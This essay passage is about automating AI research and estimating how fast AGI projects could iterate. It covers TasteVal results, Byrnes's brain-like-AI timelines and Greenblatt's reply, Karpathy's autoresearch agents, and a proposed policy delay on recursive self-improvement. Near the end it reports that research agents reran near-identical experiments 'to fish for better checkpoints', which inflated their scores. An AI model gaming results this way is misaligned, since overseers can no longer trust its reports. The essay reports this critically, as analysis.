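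The models still had weaknesses that would show up in a fair trial of any method. The strongest human experts first repeated a run to see how much the score varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models in the test, rarely repeated a run. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often found one solution that worked and spent their remaining time adjusting its settings.

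A researcher who could predict the outcome of an experiment wouldn't have to run it, so Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. A naive forecast assumes that each score will equal the previous one. The models closed half the gap between the accuracy of that forecast and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of it by late 2030. Some experiments would then be unnecessary, though the experiments tested here were small variations on tasks where the model could see earlier results.

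### What a fixed coder and set tasks leave out

Using the same Coder for everyone separates the choice of experiments from the skill of programming them. It also removes part of ordinary research, because a Researcher who never sees the code can't notice a mistake in it. Human experts who usually write their own programs may also have worked less well through an intermediary. Jaffe and Sherburn checked the effect of the arrangement on one model, Opus 4.8, but not on people. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it had achieved through the Coder.

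The use of set tasks is a more serious limitation. Each task came with a clear goal and a score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute, whereas researchers at a leading laboratory often have to decide what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts Claude was compared against had been able to see their scores.

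All the experiments also ran one at a time on a single processor, so a multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same machine. It doesn't mean that a laboratory with thousands of processors would need only half as many. It also can't show whether good taste on small models carries over to experiments that make sense only at full size.

Nobody in the test had to choose a problem, and other evidence suggests that models are worse at choosing problems. Anthropic asked experienced researchers which proposal they preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those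 a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Plenty of runs and no new idea

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in the submissions. An AI model sorted 540 of them into four classes: known recipes with adjusted settings, new combinations of known parts, known parts with a changed structure, and solutions with at least one part that didn't exist in the literature. None fell into the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The more efficient runs got their results mostly from new combinations of known parts.

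The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were adjusted recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% changed the structure of a part. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the tasks may not have required invention. TasteVal therefore provides no evidence about the kind of discovery that Widrow missed, where the useful option wasn't among those he thought of varying.

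Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested that kind of discovery more directly for Epoch AI. They asked recent models to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a paper the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique did.

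More runs of the same kind might not have helped those agents, but the test has so far covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye chose one that was already known to work. Nobody has counted the human researchers who looked for something as good, with as much compute, and found nothing to publish.

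## How quickly an AGI project could iterate

A project to build AGI would have to fit its trial and error into a calendar. If each round of experiments takes w days of waiting for runs and h days of thinking and coding, the total time is roughly

T = n · (w + h)

where n is the number of rounds that must follow one another. A round may contain one run or a thousand. The sixty random tries of a fair trial make one round, but w is sixty times as long for a laboratory with one machine as for a laboratory with sixty.

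### Minutes, days and months

Suppose a project settles basic questions with ten-minute runs, tests the surviving ideas with five-day runs and then trains at full size for 90 days. These run lengths are invented, as are the numbers of rounds and the thinking times below. The last three columns give totals for each stage.

| Stage | Rounds | Run time | Thinking and coding per round | Total | With machines ten times as fast | With thinking ten times as fast |
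|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs | 60 | 10 minutes | 1 day | 60 days | 60 days | 6 days |
| Medium runs | 20 | 5 days | 2 days | 140 days | 50 days | 104 days |
| Full runs | 3 | 90 days | 30 days | 360 days | 117 days | 279 days |
| Whole project | | | | 560 days | 227 days | 389 days |

Faster machines save almost no time on the small runs, because the project spends only ten hours of those 60 days waiting. But they cut the project's total time by more than half, because most of the waiting comes later. Even with infinitely fast machines, the project would take 190 days of thinking and coding.

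A project may need more or fewer than three full runs. If each run has an even chance of success, the project needs two on average, or 240 days. If the team can spot a bad run after 30 days and needs another 30 to find the cause, the average falls to 180 days.

Developers also have some choice over how long a full run takes. GPT-2 was one of the leading language models of 2019. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that by March 2026 an open-source project called Nanochat could train a GPT-2 model in about two hours on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. A project that needed only a GPT-2 model could try several settings in a day. Developers who want the best possible model tend to use faster chips to train larger models, so their full runs can stay slow even as chips get faster.

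### Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for future AI, worked out a calendar for a kind of AI that nobody has built. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, made four assumptions for the sake of argument:

1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which looks like a learning algorithm.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks.
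3. People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
4. Someone will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world.

He took the amount of computation from a draft report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, then thirty years of life, or about 10⁹ seconds, take 10²⁴ operations. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations and 14 days to train. At the same rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, and the model would get about 80 seconds of experience for every second of training.

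The speed of iteration depends heavily on how efficiently a computer could run the algorithm. Cotra's central guess was that a computer would need 1,000 times as many operations as the brain figure suggests. At AlphaStar's rate, 140 days would then become 383 years, so a project would need vastly more hardware to finish in a reasonable time. Byrnes expects the factor to end up well below 1. He argues that a programmer who understands what a circuit of neurons does can write that function directly, without simulating the neurons. In his example, one line of code with a sine function could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm.

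Byrnes thinks a project would need as few as one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller studies. His precedent is GPT-3. He believes OpenAI trained it at full size only once, with all its settings extrapolated from smaller models, and that it worked well enough the first time. That is sufficient for a project that needs a working system rather than the best one. GPT-3 was too large for its training data but still outclassed earlier language models. GPT-3 is a weaker precedent for a new algorithm, though, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-2, a smaller model of the same kind, and knew that larger ones tended to do better.

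Byrnes concludes that it is plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that training time would add less than five years. Five years is a generous allowance, since two runs of 140 days take about nine months and 13 would fit into the full period. He also notes that a team might be able to rescue a flawed run without starting again.

Byrnes allows more time for building tools than for waiting for results. Seven years passed between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-2 in 2019, with the main software packages for neural networks and Google's specialised chips arriving in 2015 and 2016. Developers of a new kind of algorithm would need some new tools, but they would already have processors, investors and engineers, so Byrnes suggests three to six years for this stage. He thinks a project could plausibly get from understanding the algorithm to well-tested industrial systems in under ten years altogether.

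### Limits that more chips might not remove

The 140-day figure is based on the assumption that a brain-like algorithm would divide among many processors as easily as AlphaStar did. Byrnes himself raises an objection to this assumption. In 2015 the research group AI Impacts compared how many messages brains and supercomputers could pass between their parts each second, and the best supercomputers fell somewhat short of a brain. If passing messages is the bottleneck, a simulated brain would run no faster than a real one, and thirty years of experience would take decades.

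Byrnes replies that the comparison assumes messages travel between randomly chosen parts of the machine, whereas most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips shared the work, each would handle a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, and most messages would stay on one chip. He calculates that the traffic between chips would be roughly a thousandth of the AI Impacts figure. The calculation is rough, because two ways of estimating how many fibres cross a boundary between cubes gave answers that differed by a factor of 17, and Byrnes says he is not an expert on parallel computing. But even with the higher estimate, the traffic would be less than a hundredth of the AI Impacts figure.

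Real-world experience could be a harder limit if a model had to control a robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling objects and talking to people, to become an AGI, and several robots couldn't share the work. Byrnes thinks this very unlikely. He expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply almost all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end. If the robot did need 20,000 hours, one run would take 2.3 years without a break, however fast the processors were, and two runs would use up nearly all of Byrnes's five years.

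### A final stage of weeks or years

Byrnes has since argued that the final stage of development would be much faster. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never become AGI and that a brain-like algorithm eventually will. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects the brain-like AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. He says the work in between might take 0 to 30 person-years, in contrast to the millions projected in the forecast *AI 2027*.

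His main reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. A brain-like algorithm would have to reach human understanding by itself. Until then, it would look unimpressive beside language models and attract little attention. He argues that by the time it did something language models couldn't, its developers would already have solved nearly every problem that could keep it from superintelligence.

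He expects a complete training run to take "maybe a couple weeks" on something like ten H100s. He bases this on a speed-up of 100-fold or more over human learning. At exactly 100-fold, thirty years of human learning would take 110 days. Finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of almost 800-fold, or far less than thirty years' worth of learning.

He also asks why anyone would start a year-long training run when they could spend a few months making the program faster. By the formula, if three months of engineering make a 12-month run ten times as fast, the project finishes in 4.2 months instead of 12, and every later run takes about five weeks.

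If Byrnes is right about the hardware, there would be almost no distinction between small and full runs. Even a fair trial of 59 random combinations of settings could be run at full size in two weeks on 590 processors.

In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes this order of events. He expects weaker versions of the new algorithm to come first and to run on far larger clusters of machines. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming processor, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also make the new algorithm useful sooner by combining it with imitation of human text. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years to reach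 their present state.

Greenblatt thinks the slow step is improving efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take many separate discoveries. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast language models have become more efficient. In one, the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, so a thousandfold improvement would take more than six and a half years. At Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, it would take about five years. Byrnes thinks these rates reflect language models' dependence on data and computing power, and wouldn't apply to a brain-like algorithm.

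Both sides can find support in the history of Go programs. Greenblatt points out that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best. But Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the human range.

Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small useful steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that are each useful alone. The reply was that a copy needn't work in stages just because the original did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. Neither argument establishes how many rounds the final stage would need, and there is no early version of the algorithm to test. Greenblatt expects the transition to take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, so the short end of his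 forecast overlaps with Byrnes's.

### A known kind of model and a new one

A company training another large language model already knows which settings matter, and it has rules for transferring them from small models to large ones and records of learning rates that worked before. With a new kind of model, researchers would have to find all this out again, and the old rules could mislead them. This can happen even with a modest change, such as switching optimizers. Muon lost most of its advantage when it was used with a rule made for AdamW.

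We can roughly estimate the difference using the stage lengths from the first table. Suppose a known kind of model needs 20 small rounds, 5 medium rounds and 1 full run, while a new kind needs 200, 40 and 3.

| Project | Total | With machines ten times as fast | With thinking ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind of model | 175 days | 72 days | 121 days |
| New kind of model | 841 days | 417 days | 508 days |

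Faster machines speed up both projects more than faster thinking does, but the difference is smaller for the project with unfamiliar models. This follows from the assumption that unfamiliar models need many more small rounds of experiments, in which people do most of the work and the machines are mostly idle.

The second project is in a similar position to researchers in the 1980s, but a team today would have big advantages. It could try hundreds of settings automatically, check whether signals fade or explode between layers, and plot the results of runs of several sizes before giving up.

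Neither row includes the time needed to think of the new kind of model. Byrnes guesses that the next one is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, compared with two years at most for the final stage. On his view, a shortage of ideas delays AGI far more than slow runs do.

### AI agents that run the loop

AI agents are already shortening the thinking time on small runs. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy published the results of a system he called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, starts a short run with a fixed time limit, checks whether one measure of quality has improved, and uses the result to choose its next change. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent completed 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster.

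That is one experiment about every four minutes, including the agent's thinking time, and one useful change every two and a half hours. A person running one experiment a day would take almost two years to finish the same 700. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried the system on a model trained on company data. He reported 37 experiments overnight and a 19% gain in performance.

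Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and it trained 11% faster. Since the changes also helped the larger model, the gains were probably not all luck. But that model was still fairly small, and each change saved only about half a percent on average. Nobody has reported how much of the saving would remain in a model as large as the leading ones.

Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to adopt the method. They would let a swarm of agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". His own training program had only 630 lines. He acknowledged that the work is far more complex at scale, but called it "just engineering".

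Promotion can only pick ideas that look promising on small models, which may be a serious limitation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the same group at MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the progress to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. A swarm that had tested those innovations only in five-minute runs could have discarded some of the most valuable ones.

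Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of programs that search automatically for good settings and designs. Karpathy replied that those programs were far weaker, because his agent can write any code it likes, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. AutoML mostly tried random or evolutionary variations within a range set by people. An agent that can rewrite the whole program isn't confined to that range, so in principle it could make the kind of change that Widrow never considered, such as replacing a step function with a smooth curve.

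In practice, fully autonomous research agents have a narrow range of ideas and a short-sighted habit of pursuing the nearest improvement, according to *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026). Ha's remedy is a system in which a controller manages several agents in parallel and checks their work at each stage. With a person involved, a development version produced a paper that a 2026 conference on artificial life accepted. Another system, the AI Scientist, handles everything from the idea to the finished paper and then reviews its own work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a conference workshop, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

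An agent also has to judge its results correctly, and bad judgement does more harm when the loop is fast. In the test by Owen and Bye, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time. When they struggled, they repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of twenty runs will typically be almost two standard deviations above it, even when the method does nothing. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The figure would have been 35% if Owen and Bye had counted the reruns and ignored that Sol's method made training slower.

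Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training and had plenty of computing time, but they didn't carry out its idea well enough to fully match its result. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that compute was not the bottleneck for the research agents it tested.

People therefore have to check what the agents report. If an agent proposes 20 improvements after two days and a person needs half a day to verify each one, verification takes ten days. Even with 350 experiments a day, the project can advance only as fast as people verify the results.

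### A waiting period set by policy

If agents become reliable enough to remove most of that human time, governments or companies might decide to add delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed "speed limits" as one of five principles for a law on leading AI models. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human help, developers would have to wait before using a new leading model to improve future ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

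The wait is an extra term in the calendar formula that neither faster chips nor faster thinking can reduce. It applies once per generation of models, so it matters more when generations are shorter. The table assumes that work on each generation can't begin until the previous model is free to help.

| Waiting period | Generations a year, at 120 days of work each | Generations a year, at 12 days of work each |
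|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 30 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 14 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version of the wait. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the wait covers research aimed at improving future models and applies after the company trains any model that advances the frontier. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the period may grow.

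Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses some of its lead, which is one reason he wants a law that binds its competitors too.

Such a law would be easiest to enforce on the few companies that train very large models. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could learn on ten processors, tens of thousands of groups could eventually train one. He doubts regulators could keep track of them.
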